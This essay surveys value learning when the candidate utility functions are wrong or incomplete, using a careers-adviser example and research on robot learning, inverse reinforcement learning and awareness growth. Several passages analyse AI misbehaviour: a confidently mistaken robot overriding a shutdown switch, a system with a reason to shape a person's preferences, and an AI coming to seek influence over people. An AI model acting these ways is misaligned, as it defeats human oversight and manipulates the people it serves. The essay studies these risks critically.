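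Suppose the school-leaver judges u1 and u2 by whether she enjoys her evenings. She assumes that she will enjoy 90% of evenings spent on the subject she values and 20% of evenings spent on the other. But she holds u3, so she enjoys only 20% of evenings spent on either. After one dull evening of music, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of u2, so she switches to mathematics. One dull evening of mathematics brings the odds back to even. She will go back and forth indefinitely, spending about half her evenings on each subject. Esponda and colleagues show that in some earlier examples where an agent's choices never settle, the proportion of time the agent spends on each option still converges.

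To her, this may feel like ordinary indecision between two subjects. A diary would show her that something else is wrong. If she splits her evenings equally, both u1 and u2 imply that she should enjoy about 55% of them, but she enjoys only 20%.

### Testing the list as a whole

The diary works because it lets the adviser compare each candidate with the evidence instead of with the other candidates. A low probability of the record under a candidate isn't enough to reject that candidate, since any long record is improbable in its exact details. Any exact sequence of ten fair coin tosses, for example, has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The adviser needs to know whether the record is unusual compared with the other records the candidate could have produced.

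He could decide in June that he will doubt his list if she visits the ward at least twice in ten Saturdays. If u1 or u2 is correct, this will happen about 0.15% of the time, so false alarms will be rare. If u3 is correct, it is almost certain to happen. He should choose the test before he sees the data, because he could find something odd about almost any record afterwards.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe another warning sign, which appears when the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the posterior, does much better than any one candidate. If the prior and the candidate set are right, this should hardly ever happen, because the chance that the average beats the correct candidate by K or more in total log probability is at most exp(−K). In their simulation, the average beat the best candidate by an amount that should have had a probability below exp(−30). But this sign would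 not help the adviser after ten ward visits, because no average of u1 and u2 predicts the visits better than the better of the two does.

A more useful comparison for him is with someone who chooses at random. Such a person would pick the ward ten times running with a probability of about one in a million, which is far higher than 5 in 10²³.

### Learning less from what the candidates can't explain

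Roboticists have built this comparison into a learning rule. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) starts with a robot that learns from people who push its arm while it works. If someone pushes the arm away from her body, a robot that doesn't represent distance from people may infer that she wants the arm nearer the table, because the push also moved it that way. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to learning from people who guide the arm through a whole task.

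The method treats the 0.5 in the adviser's formula as a further unknown, β (beta):

P(option | u, β) is proportional to exp(β × u(option)).

A high β means the person reliably picks what the candidate ranks highest, and a β of 0 means her choices look random. The robot updates its probabilities for each combination of candidate and β. If a candidate explains the input well, high values of β become probable. If none does, the robot ends up with a low β for every candidate, which Bobu and colleagues interpret as low confidence that it has understood her.

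The adviser can do the same by allowing β to be either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability. After ten ward visits, 0 is more than a hundred trillion times as probable as 0.5, even if u1 gives the ward its extra point. When β is 0, every option has a probability of 1/4 under every candidate, so the visits don't favour any of them. The odds therefore fall from 143 to 1 back to even, with u1 and u2 at 0.5 each. He still doesn't know what she values, but he can tell that his list doesn't explain her choices.

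Grünwald and van Ommen propose a related remedy, raising the probability of the evidence to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. A power of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a power of 0.1, the ten visits would move the odds to only 1.64 to 1. Their algorithm sets the power from the data, and in the simulation with the flat line it used about 0.4 and predicted well.

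### Three studies with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate utility functions were 19 ways of weighting three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The participants had four tasks.

| What participants tried to show | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
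|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear favourite, and low confidence in every candidate |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some cases, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Often unclear from one demonstration, but correct from all 12 together |

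The first two rows show what the researchers hoped for. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body happened to avoid the laptop too, so a wrong candidate explained them well. In the fourth, most people lowered the cup gradually, but the best path according to the robot's formula went straight down to the table and stayed there, so the robot had trouble recognising what they wanted even though it could represent it.

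In the second study, which both papers report, another 12 people pushed the arm as it moved. Here the robot estimated β by comparing the effort of each push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup ends up slightly lower, she probably wasn't trying to lower it. The estimates were significantly higher when the person was correcting a known feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant for unknown features still changed the known ones, so a robot that learned equally from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

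In the third study, 12 new participants corrected the robot while it was learning. They worked with both the new method and an older one that treats every correction as fully reliable. In two of the four tasks, the robot had no representation of the feature they had to correct. On those tasks, its movements were significantly closer to the intended ones with the new method (p = 0.001). On the other two, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

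Those ratings make sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one. The studies were small and used simple tasks with a few hand-picked features, so they demonstrate the idea but don't show how well it would work on a large candidate set.

The right response to low confidence depends on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone might stop and ask for clarification, while one that gets only occasional corrections might ignore those it can't explain. Ignoring a push it can't explain is reasonable for a robot carrying a cup, but it would be a poor policy for the adviser, because he would discard ten Saturdays of the best evidence he has about what the school-leaver is coming to value.

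### When a wrong candidate fits

The confusion between the laptop and the person's body points to a general limit on tests of fit, which can't reveal that the right utility function is missing if a wrong candidate predicts the observed behaviour well. Suppose the school-leaver's mother is a nurse on the ward, and the adviser's list includes a candidate on which pleasing her mother matters most. This candidate makes the ten visits very probable, so β stays high and the adviser sees no sign of a problem. He would find out only if this candidate and the right utility function predicted different behaviour, for example if her mother moved to another hospital and the school-leaver kept going to the ward.

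Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong candidate and attribute the remaining mismatch to noise. The risk grows with the size of the candidate set, since a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong candidate that fits. They think the robot then needs many varied inputs, so that no single wrong candidate can explain them all. A modeller who adds candidates to avoid leaving out the right utility function therefore also makes it harder to detect when that function is still missing.

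They also admit that the method can't distinguish a missing candidate from a mistake about how people choose. In the fourth demonstration task, the right candidate was available but still looked doubtful because people didn't move as the formula assumed. If the adviser sees low confidence, he might need a new candidate or a better account of how the school-leaver decides what to do on a Saturday.

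### Mistakes that leave no trace

A program that is mistaken about how people choose can also fit their behaviour perfectly and still reach the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which of these mistakes are harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. The program assumes a rule for how people choose, then looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under that rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake in the rule is harmless exactly when people's real rule always produces the behaviour that the assumed rule would have produced from an equivalent reward function. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if, for example, they rank all courses of action in the same order.

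Suppose a program assumes a β of 0.5 and can consider any utility function for the school-leaver's four options. If her β is really 1, the program will infer utilities twice as large as her real ones, but it will still find the best option because the order is the same. But suppose she holds u1 and has stage fright, which makes her choose as if music were worth 5 instead of 10. The program will infer that she prefers the mixture, which is worth 6, and recommend the general course. Its inferred function fits her choices perfectly, so no test of fit on those choices can reveal the mistake.

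This first analysis counted an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the size of the error, using a distance that is 0 when two functions rank all courses of action the same way. They conclude that a very mild mistake about how people choose can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function, but they don't establish how large the errors usually are. They also argue that nobody will ever have a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour, so some risk of such errors will always remain.

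### Confidence and the off-switch

False confidence is especially dangerous in an agent that can act on it. Ryan Carey has constructed examples of assistance games in which an error in the robot's candidate reward functions removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The earlier off-switch example can show how this might happen. The robot thought an action was worth either 10 or −10 to the human, with a 0.6 chance of the good case. Suppose it also thinks she makes the wrong decision about the switch 5% of the time. If she presses it, the chance of the good case falls to about 0.07, and the robot has strong reason to stop.

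But suppose the robot has already become confident, at the adviser's odds of 143 to 1, in a wrong candidate that values the action at 10. When she presses the switch, the odds fall only to about 7.5 to 1. The robot concludes that she probably pressed it by mistake and still gives the action an expected value of about 7.7, so it would override the switch if it could. Her command is strong evidence that the robot has misunderstood her, but the robot can interpret it only as evidence about the candidates on its list and about her reliability.

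### Checking results against expectations

People can sometimes recognise that a plan is wrong without being able to say which value it neglects. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) bases a definition of misspecification on this. A user expects an agent to reach certain situations and avoid others, and picks a reward function that she thinks will lead it to do so. The function is misspecified if some plan that is optimal under it violates one of her expectations.

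On this definition, there may be no true reward function to find. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a supervisor wants a machine to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but she has mixed them up, so no reward function both looks right to her and makes the machine press the safe switch. Her expectation that the machine will end up in the safe state is still a sound guide. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the machine use the reward function as a clue to what she expects, and ask her questions to find out more.

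The adviser could do something similar by describing an ordinary week at the music college to the school-leaver and asking what is wrong with it. If she says she would miss the patients, he learns that his list is incomplete, even if neither of them can yet write down u3. The check works only if she notices the problem when she hears the plan, and in June, before she had been on the ward, she would not have noticed it.

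## Adding a utility function, or working without a fixed set

Once somebody has described u3 to the adviser, he can add it to his list. The probabilities still have to add up to 1, so any probability he gives u3 has to come from u1 and u2. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step. The adviser is undergoing awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility that was not in one's earlier space of possibilities.

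### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010). The agent scales down all the old probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If the adviser gives u3 a probability of 0.1, u1 and u2 drop from 0.5 each to 0.45 each. The name fits because Bayes' rule would undo the change if he later ruled out u3, returning u1 and u2 to 0.5 each.

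With these probabilities, the nursing option is again worth 0.8, so the school-leaver should now pay the 0.5 deposit she refused when the list had two candidate utility functions.

The argument for the rule uses bets. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that gives her an evening with her friends if u1 turns out to be hers and a bet that gives her the same evening if u2 does. The evening is worth the same to her under u1 and u2, so she must think them equally likely. Now she becomes aware of u3, and a box of chocolates is added to both bets in case u3 is hers. Karni and Vierø assume that she will still be indifferent, because the bets differ only in the cases she already knew about. If so, she must still think u1 and u2 equally likely.

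The rule fixes only the ratios. If u3 has probability p, then u1 and u2 have (1 − p)/2 each. Keeping the other three places open is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p, and keeping all four open is worth 10, so the nursing option is worth 8p. She should pay the deposit only if p is above 1/16. Reverse Bayesianism allows any p, so it doesn't determine whether she should pay.

Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't supply a prior either. It shows how to work out an agent's prior from her choices, and an economist can work out p in the same way after the agent's awareness has grown. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to describe the school-leaver, but it doesn't help her decide, because the choice that would reveal her p is the one she is trying to make.

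Extra assumptions can narrow down the new probabilities a little. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, ask what would fix all of them. Suppose the school-leaver realises there is a 0.1 chance that she might come to care about nursing as well as her favourite subject. She now has four possibilities: music or mathematics, each with or without nursing. Reverse Bayesianism gives the two old ones 0.45 each but leaves open how to divide the remaining 0.1. If caring about nursing is independent of which subject she prefers, the two new ones must get 0.05 each. Chakravarty and colleagues warn that independence often fails. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Their theorem also takes the 0.1 as given, because they assume the agent learns it when she makes the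 discovery.

### New outcomes and new values

Applying the rule to values goes beyond what Karni and Vierø proved. In their model, a state of the world specifies the consequence of each available act. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. Their example of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans did not know was a risk of sex before the voyages to the Americas. Their example of a new act is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which was a new way to produce familiar consequences, electricity and explosions.

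In all these cases the agent keeps her old tastes. Karni and Vierø assume that she still ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before, so her new utility function agrees with her old one wherever both apply.

The school-leaver doesn't meet this assumption. With two candidates, a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the general course and a 1/6 chance of the nursing year is worth 5, the same as the music place. After she adds u3 at 0.1, the average utilities are 5.6 for the general course, 1 for nursing and 4.5 for music. The lottery is now worth about 4.8, so she prefers it to the music place. She has discovered no new outcome, but she values an old one more than before. A modeller who uses reverse Bayesianism here keeps Karni and Vierø's conclusion about probabilities but drops one of their assumptions about tastes, so he needs another justification for that conclusion.

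Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, notes that he and Ma tested the assumption of stable tastes in an earlier experiment and couldn't reject it. But the participants became aware only of additional prizes in some lotteries, which was unlikely to change what they cared about.

### When the ratios should change

A new idea can also change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a person who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. The person concludes that the partner and the friend are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which had never occurred to the person. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm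 friendship, and this change in the ratio between two old possibilities seems reasonable.

Another of their examples adds a finer description rather than a new explanation. A filmgoer doesn't know whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably chose a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers. This makes her think a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before.

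Defenders of the rule can reply that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once the party is a possibility, so no ratio between old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because the person would naturally say the question had been the same all along. Another reply is that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she should have worked out earlier that an easy film was likely. But she couldn't have inferred this without the idea of language difficulty. A third reply is that the agent first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping her ratios, and soon afterwards learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing in the supposed second stage could count as learning. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) defends a different two-stage account, in which the agent first revises which possibilities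 she recognises and only then extends her beliefs to them. On this view, some apparent counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism proposed by the philosopher Anna Mahtani show that the first stage needs its own theory.

Steele and Stefánsson attribute the problem to how possibilities depend on concepts. In their model, each possibility specifies which of the agent's basic propositions are true. Adding a proposition about language difficulty therefore replaces each old possibility with a longer one, and no part of her old beliefs is clearly unaffected. They also consider a weaker rule, which preserves her old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. This rule fails for the film, where one of the old possibilities is certainly true. They leave open whether it holds when an agent adds a wholly new alternative, as with the party.

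The utility functions u1, u2 and u3 exclude one another, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible when the old and new possibilities are mutually exclusive. Even so, the school-leaver's new concepts could change how she reads her old evidence. Suppose she used to play the piano at a care home and loved it. She gave this a probability of 0.8 if music mattered most to her (u1) and 0.2 if mathematics did (u2), so the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of u1. On the ward, she notices how much she likes the company of frail old people. Someone with u2 could easily have enjoyed the care home for that reason, so she raises the 0.2 to 0.6, and the odds fall to 4 to 3. The adviser should therefore check that his evidence model still makes sense for the candidates he already had before he applies the rule.

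A discovery may even rule out an old possibility altogether. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original theorem to allow for this.

Schipper shows that the ratios can also change because the agent was slightly unsure of her prior. Suppose the school-leaver is 90% confident that u1 and u2 are equally likely, and 10% confident that u1 is twice as likely. She acts on the prior she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, there may be ten plausible ways to extend the first prior and only one way to extend the second. The 90% is then split into ten shares of 9%, so she trusts the second prior most, at 10%, and now acts as if u1 is twice as likely. If she averaged over all the priors instead of picking one, the chance of u1 relative to u2 would stay the same. Schipper's broader point, which doesn't depend on this example, is that if an experience shows that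 the basis for someone's prior was badly incomplete, it isn't clear why she should trust its ratios. He thinks reverse Bayesianism is more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for the transformative experiences that interest L. A. Paul.

### Whether people keep their ratios

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people follow the rule. Their working paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, has the same main title as Karni and Vierø's. In one experiment, participants watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. The experimenters then revealed a second urn containing a new prize and tipped its contents into the first. Participants estimated the probabilities of the prizes before and after the new one appeared. The experimenters had warned only some of them that new prizes might appear. In a second experiment, participants drew coloured marbles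 from an urn without knowing which colours to expect.

In both experiments, participants didn't systematically depart from the old ratios, although they made well-known mistakes in ordinary Bayesian updating. Before the surprise in the first experiment, participants on average assigned zero probability to prizes they had not seen, even when they had been warned that new ones might appear. Those who had been warned also asked a higher price to give up the gamble, which Becker and colleagues interpret as hope rather than fear of the unknown. In the marble experiment, where surprises were easier to expect, about a third of participants still thought an unseen colour was possible after 30 draws.

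Adding a red marble to an urn doesn't change how many black and white ones are in it, so in these experiments the rule follows from the physical set-up. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version, also covers cases where the old arrangement might have been replaced. In those cases, people eventually abandoned their picture of the old world for a completely different one. The school-leaver's months on the ward could be like either case. She may have added one more thing to care about, or she may have changed so much that her old weighing of music against mathematics no longer applies. No one in these experiments was uncertain about their own values, so the results don't show which is more common.

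### Reserving probability for what is not on the list

The adviser could have set the 0.1 aside in June instead of taking it from u1 and u2 when u3 turned up. He would then have given 0.45 to u1, 0.45 to u2 and 0.1 to a catch-all, the hypothesis that the right utility function is not on his list. When he learns of u3, he might give it 0.06 and leave 0.04 in the catch-all. The old candidates then keep their exact probabilities as well as their ratio. Schipper illustrates this with an urn. Someone who has drawn red and blue balls from it gives red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When a green ball appears, its probability comes out of the 1/4 for "a new colour".

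Philosophers of science worked on this idea long before anyone applied it to values. In 1980, Clark Glymour raised what became known as the problem of new theories. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't assign special relativity a probability because no one had thought of it, so it is unclear how evidence could later have made it probable for them. Abner Shimony had already suggested in 1970 that scientists should keep some probability for theories they hadn't formulated. Later authors have used a single catch-all for these theories, a separate placeholder for each one, or a fixed hierarchy of abstract theories that scientists gradually fill in.

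Steele and Stefánsson object that placeholders and hierarchies restrict what an agent can later think of, while a bare catch-all may mean too little to her. To define "everything else", she seems to need to grasp the full range of possibilities, and by assumption she can't describe some of them. They concede that an agent may well have a catch-all, since people do have beliefs about things they can't specify precisely. They deny only that rationality requires one, though some philosophers think it does.

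The size of the reserve can at least come from experience. In a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, an agent bases it on how often she has been surprised before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for a related problem, estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches belongs to a species she has never seen. Their estimate is the number of species she has caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals she has caught. The adviser could ask 200 former students what they came to value most in their work. If 20 gave an answer that nobody else gave, he could set the reserve at 20/200 = 0.1 for the next student. This depends on her being like the others, and he still wouldn't know what her unexpected value would be.

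The catch-all also needs an evidence model, but it has no content from which to derive predictions, so the adviser cannot work out how likely ten Saturdays on the ward were if the school-leaver's real utility function was not on the list. He might stipulate that an unlisted value makes each of the four options equally likely every week, which has the same effect as allowing β to be 0 in Bobu and colleagues' method. He could then conclude from the ten ward visits that his list was wrong, but not what to add to it.

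### What nursing is worth under "something else"

In June, the school-leaver also has to know what each option would be worth if the catch-all were true. The expected utility of an option is

0.45 × u1(option) + 0.45 × u2(option) + 0.1 × (its utility under the catch-all).

If she gives every option the same number in the last term, that number cancels out of every comparison. She will choose exactly as if she had no catch-all, and the nursing option will still be worth 0.

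She could also admit that she has no idea what each option is worth and give every whole number from 0 to 10 equal probability. When she used this spread for her whole prior, the nursing option was worth about 0.54. If she uses it only under the catch-all, which has a probability of 0.1, the option is worth about 0.054, so she should refuse the deposit.

Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't now imagine. These people have a belief about how likely such a discovery is and assign a utility to the unknown consequence, even though it may not exist. Becker and colleagues explain this approach with an example from the economists Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi. A student choosing between two graduate schools thinks each could lead to a job at a research university or at a teaching college. If she adds "something I can't describe"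 as a third outcome, there are nine states instead of four. Later she realises that she might work in the private sector.

The student can have a general attitude to surprises, which an economist could measure by how much she will pay to avoid a school with an uncertain future. The school-leaver, by contrast, already knows about the outcome, a year of nursing, but lacks the point of view from which it would be worth a 10. Giving "something I can't describe" a single number expresses how she feels about surprises now, but it doesn't rank her four options by the values she might later hold.

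She can do somewhat better by thinking about what would help her whatever she came to value, which probably includes time and money. Suppose that deferring her choice for a year lowers her utility by 0.3 if u1 or u2 is hers, but raises it by 5 if she turns out to have an unlisted value, because she is still free to act on it. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so she should defer. She had to guess the 5, but she can at least think about how large it should be without knowing what the unlisted value is. A catch-all can therefore support general caution, but not a deposit on nursing unless she has some reason to think the missing value favours nursing.

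### Teaching the missing feature

Someone who already understands the missing value can teach what a catch-all leaves unspecified. Bobu and colleagues' earlier robot could detect that nothing on its list explained a person's push, but it couldn't learn what the person wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by some of the same researchers, a robot that can't explain a correction with its existing features asks the person to demonstrate the missing feature separately from the task.

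She does this by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she might start directly above the laptop and move away. Every point on the path should then score higher than every later point, so one movement provides many comparisons. The robot trains a neural network, φ, to turn raw positions into scores that fit them:

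P(s scores above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

It then adds φ to its list of features and returns to the person's corrections to learn how much weight to give it. Compared with learning a whole reward function from demonstrations of the task, this method needed less human data and produced rewards that worked better in new situations, both in tests on a robot arm and in a study with people using a simulated one.

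The robot's candidate set becomes much larger, because each possible weight on the new feature adds a candidate. But the method needs a teacher who knows what is missing and can produce examples of it. The school-leaver couldn't do this in June, but by September she might be able to teach her adviser what matters on a ward by describing a series of shifts, from the most worthwhile to the least.

A language model can sometimes take the teacher's place. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes features that might explain what a person did, and a standard learning method then finds their weights. If the features still don't explain the behaviour, the language model proposes more. Like the careers adviser who has talked to hundreds of nurses, a language model trained on what people have written may recognise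 a value that is new to the school-leaver, but it has much less relevant evidence if the value is new to everyone.

### Gaps in place of probabilities

All these repairs assume that one utility function is correct and that the agent is trying to find it. Some models drop that assumption. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, start with an agent who can't yet compare some of her options. Her set of utility functions describes the comparisons she can already make. She definitely prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher.

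With u1 and u2 in the set, the school-leaver can't rank the music place against the mathematics place. But she can rank the general course above a coin toss between them, because the general course scores 6 on both functions and the coin toss scores 5. When she has to choose, she fills in the gaps with a ranking that must respect the comparisons she has already made but doesn't have to match u1 or u2. For example, she might judge each option by the lower of its two scores and take the general course. No weighted average of u1 and u2 would rank lotteries this way.

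This seems a better picture of someone making up her mind. The value learner discovers in September which function was right all along, whereas Kraus and Sagi's agent settles questions that had no answer in June. Their model also explains why she wants to keep her options open. She can't tell how she will fill in the gaps in her ranking, so she doesn't want to give up anything she might choose. She also doesn't have to assign probabilities to the ways her ranking might turn out.

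It doesn't automatically allow for new values, though. Kraus and Sagi require that she never later choose something she was willing to give up in advance. If she starts with only u1 and u2, she will be willing to give up nursing, since the general course scores higher on both, and the requirement then rules out choosing nursing in September. To allow for u3, the modeller has to treat her view of nursing as a gap rather than a settled zero. That is often more accurate, because many people who would give nursing a 0 have never thought about it.

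The drawback is that she gets less advice. Suppose the set includes u3 and she asks whether to pay the deposit of 0.5. The deposit is a waste of money under u1 and u2 but a bargain under u3, so the set doesn't settle the question. Kraus and Sagi give extra conditions under which her choices fit a weighted sum of the functions, but she needs weights for that, and they raise much the same question as the prior did. They also give conditions under which she judges each option by the least favourable weights in some range. A wide range would let her refuse the deposit, because u3 might deserve almost no weight.

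### A different utility function at each time

If the school-leaver's taste really changes, it may be more natural to say that she has one utility function in June and another in September, each correct for its time. Pettigrew develops this view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person making a decision as something like a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities, and she has considerable freedom in setting the weights.

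Suppose her June utility function is the plain average of u1 and u2. The general course would leave it unchanged, but a year of nursing would certainly lead her to hold u3.

| Option | Utility to her June self | Utility to the self it would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| General course | 6 | 6 |
| Year of nursing work | 0 | 10 |

If her later self gets a weight of w and her June self gets 1 − w, the general course is worth 6 and the nursing year 10w, so she should choose nursing if w is above 0.6. If every year of her life counts equally, w is well above 0.6, since she will have far more years as a nurse than as a school-leaver. If only her present values count, w is 0 and she should choose the general course.

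This model describes a change of taste without treating her June view as a mistake, and it makes the conflict between her selves explicit. It also removes the question of which function was correct. But its results now depend mostly on the weights, and no evidence about the world can show what those should be. Her selves also need a common scale, as the candidates do. And she still has to forecast u3 before she can give her later self any weight, so the model is no better than the original at anticipating a value she can't describe.

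The weights matter even more when someone else can influence how she changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time, partly because of what an AI system does. It compares eight definitions of serving that person well. A system that judges everything by her initial preferences would keep the school-leaver away from nursing, even if she would be glad of it for the rest of her life. A system that judges by her final preferences would approve of nursing, but it would also have a reason to make her easy to please. A more cautious definition requires the result to be better than leaving her alone according to all her possible preferences. If she would otherwise take the general course, this definition also rules out nursing, because her June self rates nursing lower.

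Carroll and colleagues find that every definition they consider either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious, and they suspect there may be no simple solution. A value learner avoids choosing among these definitions by assuming that the right answer was fixed from the start. When that assumption is false, the modeller still makes the choice implicitly, through the evidence model. For instance, a modeller who treats whatever the school-leaver wants in September as proof of what was correct has in effect decided to judge by her final preferences.

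### Values built out of other values

Time-indexed models describe a sequence of utility functions but don't explain why one follows another. Richard Ngo's post *Value systematization* suggests that one way values can change is that an agent comes to see several of its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who cares about many separate harms that people do to nature may become an environmentalist, and a child who wants to win games may grow up to want large achievements. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, whose followers begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

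Ngo compares value development to scientific theories, which balance simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit, so the agent balances simplicity against keeping what it already cares about, which he calls conservatism. Most people are too conservative to become utilitarians, because they would have to give up too many of their other intuitions. Values can also change in the opposite direction, as when someone who set out to do good in general gradually comes to care mostly about one cause.

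The school-leaver could change in this way. In June she likes playing at the care home, helping her brother with his homework and sitting with a friend who is ill. On the ward, she comes to see all three as ways of looking after people, and nursing then seems to her the best example of what she cared about. The value is new, but it developed from things she already liked doing. The universal prior could have included the same function, but it wouldn't have explained why she moved towards that one.

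A commenter on the post questions why any agent would make such a change. If you care about three things and find a simple description that covers them, you can use it as a shortcut while still caring about the three things. Someone who loves two people may find it useful to improve the economy for everyone, but the economy remains a means. On this view, a person whose shortcut replaces their original values has lost track of what was a means and what was an end. Ngo answers that the original values are often too vague to keep. Someone who believes in both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, and a broader value would provide one. He compares this to biology, where people before Darwin had a confused idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, and Darwin's theory both explained and changed that idea.

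Both are probably right about some cases. A parent's love for a child doesn't seem to need a general principle to make it precise, and replacing it with one would be a loss. But many people can't say what their commitment to fairness requires until they have thought about why they care about it. In such cases, the old value doesn't determine whether the new one is a faithful development of it.

Ngo's post is mainly about AI systems. He worries that an AI that values forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over them. He calls the idea very speculative and lacks the precise measures of simplicity and conservatism he wants.

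Without such measures, value systematisation gives the school-leaver little direct guidance in June. "Looking after people" would cover her three activities, but so would "being needed" and "doing something difficult well". The last might favour mathematics over nursing. She can still use the idea to find new candidates, by asking which broader values would explain most of what she already enjoys. She might then add something close to u3 to her list before she has been on a ward, and know what to look out for when she gets there. To decide whether to pay the deposit, she would still have to judge how likely she was to end up with that value rather than one of the others.
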